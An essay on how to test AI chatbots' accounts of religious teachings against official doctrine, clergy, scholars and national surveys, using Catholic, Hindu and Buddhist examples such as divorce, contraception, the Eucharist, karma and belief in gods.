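# Testing AI accounts of religious teachings against what believers, clergy and scholars say

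## What is being tested, and against whose word

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answer questions about religion. Many of these questions are requests for information, such as what Sikhs believe about death, whether Islam permits interest on loans, or why Catholics confess to a priest. A model's descriptive answer to such a question is an *account* of what a religion, or a branch of it, teaches. Researchers can check an account by comparing it with a *reference*, which may be an official text, a panel of scholars or a survey of the religion's members. But two good references for the same question often disagree.

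### One question, four correct answers

If someone asks a model what Catholicism teaches about divorce, the short answer that it is a sin leaves out part of the official teaching. The *Catechism of the Catholic Church*, the Vatican's official summary of doctrine, devotes five paragraphs to divorce. It states that a consummated marriage between baptised people ends only with death, that divorce is "a grave offense against the natural law", and that a spouse who remarries is in a state of "public and permanent adultery". But it also states that a civil divorce is not a moral offence when it is the only way to secure legal rights, the care of children or an inheritance, and that a spouse who is the innocent victim of a divorce has broken no moral law.

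A priest with a remarried parishioner can also consult the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith's *Response to a Series of Questions* (2023). It answers questions that a Czech cardinal, Dominik Duka, sent the Vatican's doctrine office that year about Communion for divorced people in new unions, and explains what Pope Francis meant in *Amoris Laetitia*, his 2016 document on the family. Francis proposed that such couples abstain from sex, but in some cases, after "adequate discernment" with a priest, they may receive the sacraments even if they do not manage to abstain. Winfield (2026) reported in *Pope Leo XIV opens status check on Pope Francis' contentious opening* that Pope Leo XIV embraced this opening in October 2026. The general rule remains that remarried Catholics may not receive the sacraments without an annulment, a church decree that the first marriage was invalid.

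A historian would probably start much earlier. Origen, a third-century theologian, wrote that some church leaders had let a divorced woman remarry while her husband was alive, and he did not think them wholly unreasonable. In the fourth century, a commentator known as Ambrosiaster allowed an innocent husband, but not an innocent wife, to remarry after a spouse's sexual infidelity. Historians still argue over whether these are isolated exceptions or evidence that Christian views varied, and over whether a bishop's tolerance counts as acceptance by the Church.

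AI accounts can also be tested against what members say. In a 2015 survey by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, 61 percent of American Catholics said that getting a divorce is not a sin.

None of these answers is wrong. The user did not specify whether "teaches" meant the written doctrine, its application in a parish, its history or its influence on ordinary Catholics, so a model's answer has to rest on some interpretation of the word.

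### Reporting, asserting and advising

A second ambiguity is what kind of answer the model gives. It may report a teaching, for example, that the Catholic Church holds that a valid marriage lasts until death. It may report what members believe, for example, that most American Catholics do not regard divorce as sinful. It may assert that the teaching is true, telling the user that marriage cannot be dissolved. Or it may give advice, suggesting that the user see a counsellor before seeing a lawyer.

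Reports of teaching are tested against *official teaching*, meaning what a body with recognised authority in a tradition has laid down, where such a body exists. Reports of belief are tested against evidence about *adherents*, the people who identify with a tradition, whatever they believe or practise. The tests cover only these two kinds of report. They do not cover whether marriage is in fact indissoluble, which no catechism or poll can settle, or whether advice is good, which depends on the person who asked for it. George Chryssides, a scholar of religion who mostly studies groups he does not belong to, limits his own work in the same way. In the Religious Studies Project podcast *The Insider/Outsider Problem* (2022), he says that his job is to describe a group accurately and that he leaves aside whether its beliefs might be true.

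Much of the published research tests the advice models give rather than how accurately they describe religious teachings, and it is easy to misread. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, 2026) put 150 everyday ethical questions to 27 models, on matters such as grief, forgiveness and infidelity. A *model judge*, a language model that scores another model's answers against a rubric, gave full marks to any answer that mentioned a religion, a religious practice or a religious leader. The models brought up religion less than a survey of 1,125 Americans suggested people expect. An answer that garbled the doctrine of baptism would have scored as well as an accurate one. The team chose the 150 questions from a pool of 343 because they showed the greatest mismatch between models and people, so the size of the gap does not carry over to everyday questions in general.

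### What each reference can show

An official text has fixed wording and a known author, and anyone can look it up. It is the best evidence of what a religious body has laid down, but it doesn't show whether anyone believes it. It can also mislead about official teaching. For example, a tester who relied only on the catechism's paragraphs on divorce would miss the 2023 reply. Many traditions have no comparable text. No office speaks for all Hindus or all Sunni Muslims, so a tester who insists on an official text must either leave them out or treat some text as more authoritative than it is.

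Clergy can explain how a rule is applied to a real person, which the text does not. But a single cleric is a weak reference. The Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith wants bishops to set criteria for their own dioceses, so two priests in neighboring dioceses could give different answers and both be faithful to Rome. A panel is better, provided the testers publish who sat on it.

Scholars can date a teaching, compare branches of a religion, and correct a community's account of its own past. Their expertise does not give them authority to decide what binds a believer today, and they have their own schools of thought and disagreements.

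Surveys record what adherents tell a pollster, with a known margin of error. They are the natural reference for reports of belief, but the wording of the questions matters. In the Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 162 Survey* (2025), 1,787 US Catholics gave their views on what the Church "should" do about birth control, married priests and other matters. A Catholic who wants the Church to allow birth control may know that it does not, so the results cannot be used to check an account of what the Church teaches, or even of what Catholics think it teaches. Surveys are also less useful for small groups, because a community that makes up one percent of the population would have only about 18 people in a sample of that size. For such a community, the tester has to consult its own documents, leaders and members.

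### Insiders and outsiders

Scholars of religion have long argued over whose account of a religion to trust, a question they call the insider/outsider problem. An insider knows what it means to live by the religion, but may favour one branch of it or fail to see what is strange about it. An outsider has more distance, but may never quite understand why anyone follows it.

The best-known solution gives believers a veto. In his 1959 essay *Comparative Religion*, Wilfred Cantwell Smith proposed that a description of a religion is valid only if its believers can recognise it as theirs. He qualified this considerably. By "religion" he meant the faith in people's hearts. He granted that outsiders may discover things about what he called the externals, including doctrines and institutions, that insiders do not know and will not accept. He also granted that believers speak with authority only about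 their religion as it is now. And he considered their assent necessary but not sufficient for a good statement, because a writer can win assent by flattery.

Because of these hedges, Smith's criterion has the least force where the reference is a catechism, since an official teaching is an external in his sense. A Catholic who has never opened a catechism may well reject an accurate summary of it. The criterion has far more force for an account of what a fast or a pilgrimage means to the people who take part in it.

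An obvious objection is that believers disagree, so the result depends on which believers are chosen. A Catholic who welcomed the 2016 opening and a Catholic who thought it a mistake will not endorse the same summary of the teaching on remarriage. Bruce Lincoln made a version of this objection in *Theses on Method* (1996), arguing that scholars keep mistaking the dominant fraction of a group for the whole group, for instance when they let texts by Brahmins, the priestly caste, define Hinduism. Steven Ramey gave an extreme example on the Religious Studies Project podcast. He had written about Sindhi Hindus, a community with roots in what is now Pakistan whose practice crosses the usual border between Hinduism and Sikhism. A scholarly reviewer objected that these people might call themselves Hindu but "may be wrong about what they are".

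Historians such as Lincoln object instead that a scholar who lets the people under study decide how they are described has stopped doing scholarship. Lincoln treats believers' testimony as evidence like any other. There is little left to dispute about the past, since Smith had already conceded that believers today can't overrule the evidence about it. Origen's commentary, for example, contains his remark about remarriage whether or not a modern Catholic likes it. The objection is harder to answer for the present, because a community's description of itself may serve the people who run it.

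The criterion probably works best as a warning when testing accounts. If informed members of a branch do not recognise an account of that branch, the tester has to find out whether the fault lies in the account or in the members' knowledge of their own tradition. Their agreement with an account does not establish what any other branch teaches.

### From a gap to an error, and from errors to a tilt

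An account can differ from a reference and still be right. "Most American Catholics do not think divorce is a sin" differs from the catechism, but it is a good answer to someone who asked what American Catholics believe. The reference may be out of date, or the model's figure may be within a survey's margin of error. Every answer also has to leave something out because it is finite, as Wingate and colleagues point out.

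A gap between the AI's account and the reference counts as an error if the two still conflict after the tester has made sure they concern the same question, branch, country and date. Two kinds of error involve no false statement of fact, or none that is easy to catch. *Omission* is leaving out a teaching that the reference treats as central to the question. *Softening* is presenting a teaching as optional or disputed when the tradition itself presents it as binding or settled.

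A *tilt* is error that runs consistently in one direction. Liberal tilt is error towards permissive or revisionist readings. A model would show it if its answers on divorce repeatedly emphasised mercy and discernment and left out the Church's view of a second union as adultery. Western tilt means treating the outlook of Western Europe and North America as the religion's own. An account that gave the American poll figure as the belief of "Catholics" would show this tilt, since most Catholics live elsewhere. Majority tilt means treating the largest or best-known branch as the whole religion. For example, an account that drew a sharp line between Hinduism and Sikhism would exclude the Sindhi Hindus Ramey studied from their own religion.

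These directions can coincide or differ. Among American Catholics the permissive view of divorce is also the majority view, but in a country where most adherents are strict, a liberal tilt and a majority tilt would push an account in opposite directions. The label also depends on the reference, so anyone who reports a tilt has to name the reference. Statistical tests are needed to determine whether errors lean one way more often than they would by chance, since a single bad answer is not a tilt.

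### How a model could acquire a tilt

Developers build a model in two broad stages, and either could tilt its answers toward one reading of a religion. In the first stage, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, much of it in English and from the web. If one reading is far more common in that text than another, the model will tend to give the common one. The effect should be strongest in the *default answer*, which a model gives when the question names no school, denomination or country. The *named answer*, which a model gives when the question does specify one, could still be accurate, provided the training text covered the rarer reading at all.

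In the later stage, tuning, developers adjust the model using ratings, from people or other models, that reward helpful and inoffensive answers. If raters prefer gentle phrasing, the model will describe hard teachings more softly. That would happen across religions, and perhaps in named answers too.

Evidence on the two routes is mostly indirect. *When Personalization Becomes Bias* (2026), a study of religious framing in AI financial advice, includes a review of earlier research that traces religious bias to both uneven data and fine-tuning. The review also reports that models lean on the Abrahamic traditions (Judaism, Christianity and Islam) when they respond to moral dilemmas. Wingate and colleagues, in their own review, describe tuned models as Western and secular-rationalist. Both descriptions could be true if models give secular answers until someone raises religion, then draw on Abrahamic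 traditions. But part of the support for the secular description comes from models' opinions on American public policy, which are quite different from accounts of what a religion teaches.

*When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) makes the most direct argument that tuning shapes models' responses beyond what training text alone would predict. It examines how 20 models responded to questions about converting from one religion to another, across 14 religious categories. Every model favoured some religions over others, and different models treated the same religion differently. The study measured attitudes to conversion, so it bears on accounts of religious teachings only by analogy. It also doesn't isolate the effect of tuning, because companies differ in the text they train on as well as in how they tune. Asking one model the same questions before and after tuning would be a cleaner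 comparison.

### Who wants such tests

Barna's *How AI Is Shaping Bible Interpretation*, a 2026 report from a US firm that polls on Christianity, found that 94 percent of Protestant pastors were concerned about AI misinterpreting scripture, compared with 83 percent of practising Christians and 74 percent of all US adults. These figures don't measure how often models get scripture wrong. They come from online surveys of 1,514 adults and 442 pastors in late 2025, which Barna ran with Gloo, a technology company that serves churches. Barna gives the pastors' figures a margin of error of 2.8 points, which looks too low, since a simple random sample of 442 would have a margin of about 4.7 points at the 95 percent confidence level. The 20-point gap between pastors and the public is much larger than either margin.

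The same research shows that pastors and churchgoers want different things from a model's answer. Where interpretations of a passage differ, 60 percent of pastors want the model to set out the main readings without choosing between them. Only 26 percent of practising Christians agree, and another 26 percent want it to name the best reading. Mbah adds in *Most pastors wary of AI misinterpreting Scripture, polling finds* that one in five practising Christians, against one in 20 pastors, want only the most widely accepted reading, which comes close to asking the model to favour the majority view.

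A third of US adults consider AI's spiritual guidance as trustworthy as a pastor's, according to Barna's *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* (2026). In July the Institute for Islamic, Christian, and Jewish Studies in Baltimore (ICJS, 2026) announced a benchmark that will put the same questions about the three religions to several models and score the answers for accuracy, tone, bias and ability to support constructive dialogue. Those qualities can conflict. For example, the catechism's phrase about public and permanent adultery is accurate but does little for dialogue. A model that softened it could score higher on dialogue and lower on accuracy, and a single combined score would hide the difference.

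## Catholic teaching compared with what priests and lay Catholics say

Catholicism is a convenient first case because the Church publishes its doctrine in numbered paragraphs and pollsters have asked Catholics for decades whether they agree with it. Catholics often say they disagree. An AI account can misstate the doctrine or what Catholics think of it, but the most important error to check for is presenting the doctrine as what Catholics believe, or the reverse.

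Contraception is the simpler question because surveys of lay Catholics give broadly consistent results. But the share of American Catholics who accept the official teaching on the presence of Christ in the Eucharist has ranged from under a third to almost three-quarters, depending on how pollsters asked the question.

### Contraception

People use "birth control" to mean two things that the Catechism treats differently. Spouses may have good reasons to space their children, and paragraph 2370 accepts abstaining from sex on fertile days as a way to do so. The same paragraph condemns as "intrinsically evil" any act, before, during or after sex, that aims to make conception impossible. This includes using condoms or the pill, and sterilisation. "Intrinsically evil" means that no motive or circumstance can make the act right. The paragraph takes its definition of these acts from *Humanae Vitae*,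 Pope Paul VI's 1968 letter on the subject.

*Most U.S. Catholics Say They Want the Church To Be 'More Inclusive'* (Tevington and Smith, 2025) reports that 84 percent of lay Catholics in the United States said the Church should allow Catholics to use birth control, based on Pew's February 2025 survey. The figure was 72 percent among weekly Mass-goers and 90 percent among other Catholics. A majority of every subgroup analysed was in favour, including Republicans and people over 65.

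The question was loosely worded, since the Church already accepts natural methods of birth control. Tevington and Smith acknowledge this, and say they chose "birth control" because respondents would understand it. Their question was also about what the Church should do, but a question about right and wrong produced similar results. In a 2016 Pew survey covered by the Jesuit magazine America, 8 percent of US Catholics called contraception morally wrong, and 89 percent thought it morally acceptable or not a moral issue at all. Rewording the question seems very unlikely to produce a majority for the official position.

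Latin American Catholics agree with U.S. Catholics, though less uniformly. Evans and Starr (2024) drew on face-to-face interviews with 3,655 Catholics in six countries that hold about three-quarters of the region's Catholics for *Many Catholics in the U.S. and Latin America Want the Church to...*. The share who wanted the Church to allow birth control ranged from 63 percent in Brazil to 86 percent in Argentina. That share had barely changed in ten years in most of the countries, but it had risen 12 points in Peru and fallen 12 points in Brazil.

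Priests' views are harder to determine. The largest recent source is the National Study of Catholic Priests, run by The Catholic Project at the Catholic University of America. *Morale, Leadership, and Pastoral Priorities* (Vaidyanathan, Cranney and colleagues, 2025) reports that the study sent a survey to 10,000 priests in 2022, received 3,516 responses, and contacted the same priests again in 2025. Their answers differ sharply by age. *Young Priests and American Catholics Today* (For Another Voice, 2025), a blog post on the second wave, reports that 70 percent of priests ordained before 1975 described themselves as progressive, while 70 percent of those ordained after 2000 chose "conservative" or "orthodox". Lay Catholics show the opposite pattern, at least in politics. In a comparison by Religion News Service, 43 percent of lay Catholics aged 65 and older call themselves conservative, against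 26 percent of those under 30.

A priest's description of himself as orthodox does not show what he thinks about contraception, however. The pollster Gallup, in its invitation to the Catholic University of America's *2025 Catholic Priest Re-interview Survey* (2025), describes the subject as priests' "well-being and pastoral priorities". A tester who wants priests' views on contraception has to use two other surveys. The *Los Angeles Times* polled 1,854 US priests by mail in 2002, and the Austin Institute, a research group in Texas, put most of the same questions to 1,036 priests in 2020 and 2021.

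Priests in the later survey were more likely to call birth control for married couples a sin, according to an article in the online journal Public Discourse. Holmes reports in *Survey Finds Catholic Priests Are Becoming More Orthodox* that recently ordained priests were also more likely than older ones to affirm the official position. Neither article gives percentages for contraception, but Holmes reports that 37 percent of priests ordained before 1981 considered sex outside marriage always sinful, compared with 89 percent of those ordained since 2000.

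These levels are rough. Regnerus, Vermurlen and Cranney (2024), in *Is Homosexuality in the Priesthood Diminishing?*, put the response rate at 37 percent for the first survey and probably under 10 percent for the second. An earlier article in Public Discourse (2021) warns against treating the second survey's respondents as a random sample. Winters (2021), in *New survey raises concerns about increasingly conservative clergy*, noted a discrepancy that supports this warning. Among priests ordained in the 1970s, 69.7 percent said in the first survey that abortion is always a sin, but only 56 percent said so in the second. Either these priests changed their minds or a different selection of them replied.

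The direction is better supported, because the 2002 survey had already found it. The Catholic League's *Another Survey of Catholic Priests* quotes the newspaper as reporting that priests under 41 were more certain than their elders that artificial birth control is sinful. In the years after *Humanae Vitae*, Time quoted a national survey of some 6,000 bishops, priests and former priests as finding that the papal condemnation "does not command majority support". An account that described American priests as quietly permissive about contraception would have been right then, but it is probably out of date for younger priests now.

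### The presence of Christ in the Eucharist

The Eucharist is the rite at the centre of the Mass, in which a priest consecrates bread and wine and people receive them as Communion. According to paragraph 1374 of the Catechism, it contains the whole Christ "truly, really, and substantially", which Catholics call the Real Presence. The substance of the bread becomes that of Christ's body, and the substance of the wine becomes that of his blood, a change the Catechism calls transubstantiation (paragraph 1376). "Substance" here means what a thing is, as distinct from how it looks, tastes or behaves in a laboratory, none of which changes.

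In 2019 Pew asked US Catholics whether they personally believed that the bread and wine of the Eucharist "actually become the body and blood of Jesus Christ" or "are symbols" of them. Only 31 percent chose the first answer, as Pew's Gregory Smith (2019) reported in *Just one-third of U.S. Catholics agree with their church that Eucharist is...*. Bishop Robert Barron called the result "a massive failure" of Catholic education, in remarks recalled by O'Loughlin (2023).

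Researchers at the Center for Applied Research in the Apostolate (CARA), a Georgetown University centre that studies the Church, suspected the wording. Their *Real Presence or "Actual Presence"* (2019) pointed out that "actually" suggests something a microscope could confirm, which is not what the Church teaches. In a 2011 survey that asked whether the bread and wine "really become" the body and blood of Christ, 63 percent of Catholics said yes.

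CARA then ran its own survey in the summer of 2022, which Gray (2023) published as *Eucharist Beliefs*. He asked 1,031 Catholics to describe in their own words what happens to the bread and wine, then to choose between Christ being "truly present under the appearance of bread and wine" and being only symbolically present, and finally to answer a plain yes or no. In an experiment late that year, the Catholic firm Vinea Research asked half of a sample of Mass-going Catholics Pew's question and the other half its own version (*Do Catholics Truly Believe in the Real Presence?*, Vinea Research, 2024).

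| Survey of US Catholics | Belief on offer | Alternative | Share affirming |
|---|---|---|---|
| American National Election Study, 2008 | bread and wine "become" body and blood | it does not happen | 74% |
| Survey for *American Catholics in Transition*, 2011 | "really become" | do not believe it | 63% |
| Pew, 2019 (Smith) | "actually become" | "are symbols" | 31% |
| CARA, 2022 (Gray) | respondent's own words | none | 35% |
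| CARA, 2022 (Gray) | "truly present under the appearance" | only symbolic, or neither | 44% |
| CARA, 2022 (Gray) | "truly present under the appearance" | no, or don't know | 57% |
| Vinea Research, 2022, Mass-goers | "actually become" | "are symbols" | 41% |
| Vinea Research, 2022, Mass-goers | "truly present in" | symbols, and "not truly present" | 69% |

The last two CARA rows, at 44 and 57 percent, show the same people's answers to almost the same sentence, so the 13-point rise came from the question's format or its place in the sequence. When the alternative was symbolism, 48 percent chose it, but when the alternatives were "no" and "don't know", 22 percent said they did not know, according to O'Loughlin. A good part of those who chose symbolism therefore had no settled view. Gray also read each person's answers together and judged that 64 percent believed in the Real Presence, a figure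 that depends on his coding as well as their answers.

Vinea's gap of 28 points is far too large to be due to chance. But the firm made two changes, replacing "actually become" and adding "but Jesus is not truly present" to the symbolic answer, so nobody can tell which mattered more. Its version is also easier to accept. A Lutheran who holds that Christ is present together with bread that remains bread could agree that he is truly present "in the bread and wine" without accepting transubstantiation. CARA's phrase, "under the appearance of", is closer to the Catechism. Vinea acknowledges that it used a consumer panel rather than a random sample, and it suspects the true figure lies between Pew's and its own.

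Pew's researchers defended the question in an article for Religion News Service, explaining that they had avoided terms such as "transubstantiation" so that ordinary lay people could answer (*Understanding US Catholics' belief in the Eucharist*, 2019). This is a reasonable way to test what people say when church vocabulary doesn't prompt them, but a less reasonable way to measure how many accept the doctrine, since a Catholic can consistently believe both that the bread is a symbol and that it has become Christ's body.

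There is little evidence that belief has collapsed, whatever its actual level. *Why the Eucharist is confusing for many Catholics (and survey researchers)* (CathNews NZ, 2019) points out that a 1994 poll with wording close to Pew's also found that one in three Catholics accepted the change in the bread and wine. Yet *Survey* (Christian, 2026), a news report, still refers to "a marked decline in belief".

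Surveys find that most weekly Mass-goers believe in the Real Presence, however the question is worded. Pew found 63 percent, Vinea 81 percent and CARA 95 percent.

The Pew Research Center's newest figures on this question for Latin America are from 2014, when it found that the "vast majority" of Catholics there said they believed in transubstantiation. Pew Research Center (2026), a newer report on religion in the region, has sections on God, reincarnation and spells but none on Communion. Pew's 2014 description of the belief also includes the word "actual", so that word does not by itself prevent a majority from agreeing. Belief may be more widespread in Latin America, or the rest of the question may have made it easier to agree. The surveys of priests' morale and moral views do not directly measure their belief in the Real Presence, so a tester should mark any claim about it as unchecked.

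### Checking an account claim by claim

Once a tester has these references, the first step is to split the AI's account into single claims, each of which could be true while the others are false. Even a small word can add a claim. For example, "Catholics now regard the bread as a symbol" contains a claim about what Catholics believe, and the word "now" adds a claim that their belief has changed.

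The tester then labels each claim as being about official teaching, clergy or adherents, and checks it only against the reference for that label. Some claims are hard to label. "Catholics believe that the bread becomes Christ's body" is common shorthand for the doctrine, but read literally it is a doubtful claim about adherents. The fairest rule is probably to label such claims according to what the user asked. If the user asked what the Church teaches, the tester labels the claim as official teaching and notes that the wording was ambiguous.

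Claims about clergy and adherents usually include words such as "most" or "few", which the tester must turn into ranges before checking the claims against a survey. "Most" means more than 50 percent. A tester might require at least 90 percent for "nearly all" and less than 15 percent for "few". The exact cut-offs are a matter of convention, but the tester has to fix and publish them before seeing any answers.

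"Many" is awkward to test because people use it for very different proportions. Evans and Starr use "Many Catholics" in their title for birth-control figures of 63 to 86 percent, where "most" would also have been true. Elsewhere, people use "many" for a quarter of a group. If the tester sets the floor at 25 percent, "many Catholics believe in the Real Presence" and "many do not" are both true, whether under Pew's wording or Vinea's. Such a claim gives the user very little information, so the tester should record it as vague instead of giving it full credit.

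The tester also has to allow for sampling error. A survey confirms a claim about "most" people if the figure is still above 50 percent after subtracting the margin of error, and refutes it if the figure is still below 50 percent after adding the margin. Otherwise the claim is undecided. In a 2022 poll for the Catholic broadcaster EWTN, 50.3 percent of Catholic voters said that the bread and wine are the body and blood of Christ "and not symbols", according to the National Catholic Register's *EWTN News Poll*. That figure is too close to 50 percent for a sample of ordinary size to settle whether "most" is correct.

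CARA put two questions about the Real Presence to the same 1,031 people in the same summer. On the multiple-choice question 44 percent affirmed it, and on the yes-or-no question 57 percent did. The margin of error was 4.45 points, too small to move either figure across the halfway mark, so the claim that most American Catholics believe in the Real Presence is false on one wording and true on the other. When defensible wordings disagree like this, the tester should record that the claim depends on wording. The tester shouldn't mark a model wrong for choosing either side, but can mark it down for presenting one figure as settled.

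Here is a sample account, made up for the purpose:

> The Catholic Church has traditionally opposed birth control, but it has eased its position as attitudes have changed. Most American Catholics want it to allow birth control, and many younger priests agree. The Church also teaches that Christ is truly present in the Eucharist, although most Catholics now regard the bread and wine as symbols.

| Claim | Label | Reference | Verdict |
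|---|---|---|---|
| The Church has opposed birth control | official teaching | Catechism 2370 | Correct for artificial methods; natural methods missing |
| It has eased its position | official teaching | Catechism 2370 | Error |
| Most American Catholics want it to allow birth control | adherents | Pew, 2025 | Confirmed, at 84% |
| Many younger priests agree | clergy | Priest surveys, 2002 and 2020–21 | Unconfirmed; the trend runs the other way |
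| The Church teaches that Christ is truly present | official teaching | Catechism 1374 | Correct |
| Most Catholics regard the bread and wine as symbols | adherents | US surveys since 2008; Pew in Latin America, 2014 | Error as worded |
| They do so "now", having once believed otherwise | adherents | US polls, 1994 and 2019 | Unsupported |

The sixth claim refers to "Catholics" without naming a country, and the verdict depends on which country is meant. If the account had specified American Catholics, whether the claim held would have depended on wording. But in Latin America, which has far more Catholics than the United States, the evidence points against the claim. If this error were repeated across many answers, it would amount to a Western bias.

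Counting the verdicts would be a poor way to score this account. Only one of its seven claims is false about doctrine, but a user who read the account to learn what the Church teaches would be misinformed on the main point.

### Mistaking dissent for a change in teaching, and the reverse

That false claim, that the Church has eased its position, is the typical error for traditions with a written doctrine and members who dissent from it. The AI account presents real dissent among members as a change made by the Church. The error is easy to miss because similar claims are sometimes true. Pope Francis did open the possibility of Communion for some remarried Catholics in 2016, but no authoritative document has changed the teaching on contraception. A tester therefore can't rely on how plausible a claim sounds, and should ask which body with authority changed the teaching, in which document, and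 when.

Knowing which rules the Church regards as changeable also helps in judging an AI account. Tevington and Smith explain that priestly celibacy is a "discipline" rather than a doctrine, and that some Eastern Catholic priests are already married. An AI account could therefore accurately describe celibacy as open to revision, but it would be softening Church teaching if it said the same about contraception.

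Journalists make related mistakes. The Washington Times (2024) presented Pew's Latin American findings as Catholics "taking a more liberal attitude" on birth control, women's ordination and celibacy. That was fair for women's ordination in Latin America. In Argentina, for example, support had risen from 51 to 71 percent in a decade. But Evans and Starr had found opinion on birth control and celibacy mostly stable, so the newspaper presented a long-standing disagreement as a trend. It did not claim that the Church had changed its teaching, but a model trained on such coverage could easily produce that claim.

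The reverse mistake is to report the teaching as what members think. "Catholics consider contraception a grave sin" is false of most Catholics in every country that Pew surveyed. A subtler mistake is to treat everyone who doesn't believe a doctrine as having rejected it. For example, it is misleading to say that most American Catholics "reject" transubstantiation, because many don't know that the Church teaches it. In Pew's 2019 survey, 43 percent of US Catholics believed that the bread and wine are symbols and thought that this was the Church's position. Only 22 percent knew the teaching and disagreed with it, and Gray, using different wording, put that group at 9 percent.

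### A Catholic index that penalises neutrality

Published tests of models on Catholicism include a University of Notre Dame study of Catholic discourse, the Catholic part of the benchmark FaithfulBench, and the Catholic Faithfulness Index (also called the Catholic Faith Index) of February 2026. The index is mainly useful as a caution, because the people who run it also make TrueCatholic AI, a chatbot with a $5-a-month plan. In *How faithful is your AI to Catholic teaching?* (2026), they put 50 questions to five general models and to their own product, and a model judge scored the answers from 1 to 5. Their product got full marks on all 50, while the best general model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 3.00.

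The makers of TrueCatholic AI disclose their conflict of interest. They left out two rival Catholic products, Magisterium AI and Truthly, because they had no reliable way to test them. TrueCatholic AI is Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 2,700 lines of doctrinal instructions. Sonnet 4.5 scored 2.56 without those instructions, so the ranking mostly compares one model given doctrinal instructions with others given none.

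The index also isn't a close measure of accuracy, because it deducts points for "neutrality violations", where a model reports a doctrine instead of asserting it. For example, if a user asks whether the Eucharist is really the Body of Christ, and the model answers that Catholics believe it is but other Christians see it differently, the index counts that as a violation, even though the answer describes Catholic teaching accurately.

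The published numbers are also inconsistent. The largest penalty is 0.60 points per violation, and no model committed more than 39 violations in 50 answers, so penalties could not lower a model's average score by even half a point. Yet all five general models lost more than that, from 0.69 points for Gemini to 1.36 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Before penalties, four of the five had scored between 3.60 and 3.69, too close to rank.

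## Hinduism, Buddhism and Islam compared with surveys of believers by country

Hinduism, Buddhism and Sunni Islam have no equivalent of the Catholic catechism, but a model can draw on many textbooks about them. The English-language ones tend to describe a system of ideas from scripture and philosophy, and many believers don't share parts of that system. National surveys, most of them by the Pew Research Center, are the best available check. They also show how much the accuracy of a claim that begins "Hindus believe" or "Muslims want" depends on the country.

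### Karma and reincarnation among Hindus

A typical textbook might say that Hindus believe the soul is born again and again, in lives shaped by its karma, until it reaches liberation, or moksha. Read literally, that sentence makes three claims about what Hindus believe. Interviewers questioned 22,975 Hindus face to face for Pew Research Center's *Religion in India* (2021). According to the report's chapter *Religious beliefs* (2021), 77 percent of Hindus believed in karma, but only 47 percent believed in moksha and 40 percent in reincarnation. More Hindus, 81 percent, believed that the river Ganges has the power to purify, which the textbook sentence doesn't mention.

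Even among Hindus who called religion very important in their lives, only 41 percent believed in reincarnation, compared with 37 percent of other Hindus. Lack of schooling doesn't explain the low overall figure either, since Indian graduates were slightly less likely than other Indians to believe in it.

Pew describes reincarnation as a mainstream teaching of Hinduism, so "Hinduism teaches rebirth" is accurate even though "Hindus believe in rebirth" is doubtful.

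Newer data fit the textbook account better. *Beliefs about the afterlife* (Evans, Lesage and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 survey in which about half of India's Hindus and 63 percent of Sri Lanka's believed in reincarnation, which interviewers defined as the belief "that people will be reborn in this world again and again". Belief may have grown in India since the earlier survey, or differences between the two surveys may have affected the answers. Either way, it is now defensible to say that about half of Indian Hindus believe in reincarnation, but not that nearly all do.

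Belief in karma also varies by place. Only 51 percent of southern Indians believed in it, compared with at least 72 percent elsewhere in the country, and Hindus followed the same regional pattern. Pew Research Center's *Buddhism, Islam and Religious Pluralism in South and Southeast Asia* (2023) reports that 89 percent of Malaysian Hindus and 95 percent of Singaporean Hindus believe in karma, even though many of their families came from southern India. Emigrants may hold on to the doctrine more firmly, or people in India and abroad may have understood the question differently.

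Belief in karma also does not distinguish Hindus from Muslims in India, since 77 percent of each group believed in it. An account that presents karma as a specifically Hindu belief may mislead readers about who believes in it in India, even if it is accurate about the belief's origins.

### Buddhism without gods, spirits or merit

Models can also give a philosophical account of Buddhism, in which there is no god, the Buddha was a teacher, and meditation leads to insight into suffering. The scholar of religion David McMahan traced the history of this account in *The Making of Buddhist Modernism* (2008). He uses "Buddhist modernism" for forms of Buddhism that grew out of contact with science, Protestant Christianity and European Romanticism from the nineteenth century on. They stress reason, private experience and meditation, and give less attention to ritual, spirits and the traditional cosmos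 of heavens and hells.

Reformers in Sri Lanka, Japan and elsewhere in Asia did much to create Buddhist modernism, partly to answer missionaries who called their religion superstitious, and McMahan does not treat it as a Western misreading. An account in this style therefore describes a real form of Buddhism, but it is wrong when it is presented as describing Buddhists in general.

Pew's 2022 survey of South and Southeast Asia offers four useful items for comparison:

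| Share of Buddhists who | Cambodia | Malaysia | Singapore | Sri Lanka | Thailand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| believe in God | 44% | 82% | 80% | 80% | 42% |
| think unseen beings exist, like deities or spirits | 73% | 77% | 79% | 57% | 71% |
| believe in karma | 97% | 81% | 90% | 95% | 95% |
| call making merit very important in their lives | 71% | 41% | 42% | 96% | 62% |

"Making merit" means doing good deeds, such as giving to monks or the poor, that improve one's future in this life or the next.

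An account of Buddhism as a religion without a god fits Thailand and Cambodia fairly well but fits Taiwan badly. In Taiwan, 87 percent of Buddhists believe in god, as do 82 percent in Hong Kong and 68 percent in Vietnam, according to Pew Research Center's *Beliefs*, a chapter on East Asia and Vietnam. In South Korea, the figure was 45 percent in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *God, spirits and the natural world*.

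The bigger weakness of the philosophical account is that it leaves out other common beliefs and practices, such as respect for spirits and veneration of ancestors. In all five countries in the table, most Buddhists think that unseen beings exist. In every country except Thailand (29 percent), most also say that someone who doesn't respect deities or spirits cannot be truly Buddhist. Evans, Cooperman and colleagues (2024) report in *Ancestor veneration, funerals and afterlife beliefs* that the vast majority of Buddhists in Hong Kong, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Vietnam had burned incense for their ancestors in the past year. Just over half of South Korean Buddhists had felt an ancestor's spirit help them. At least half of Buddhists in each place believed in rebirth, so an account that reduced rebirth to a metaphor would also contradict their belief.

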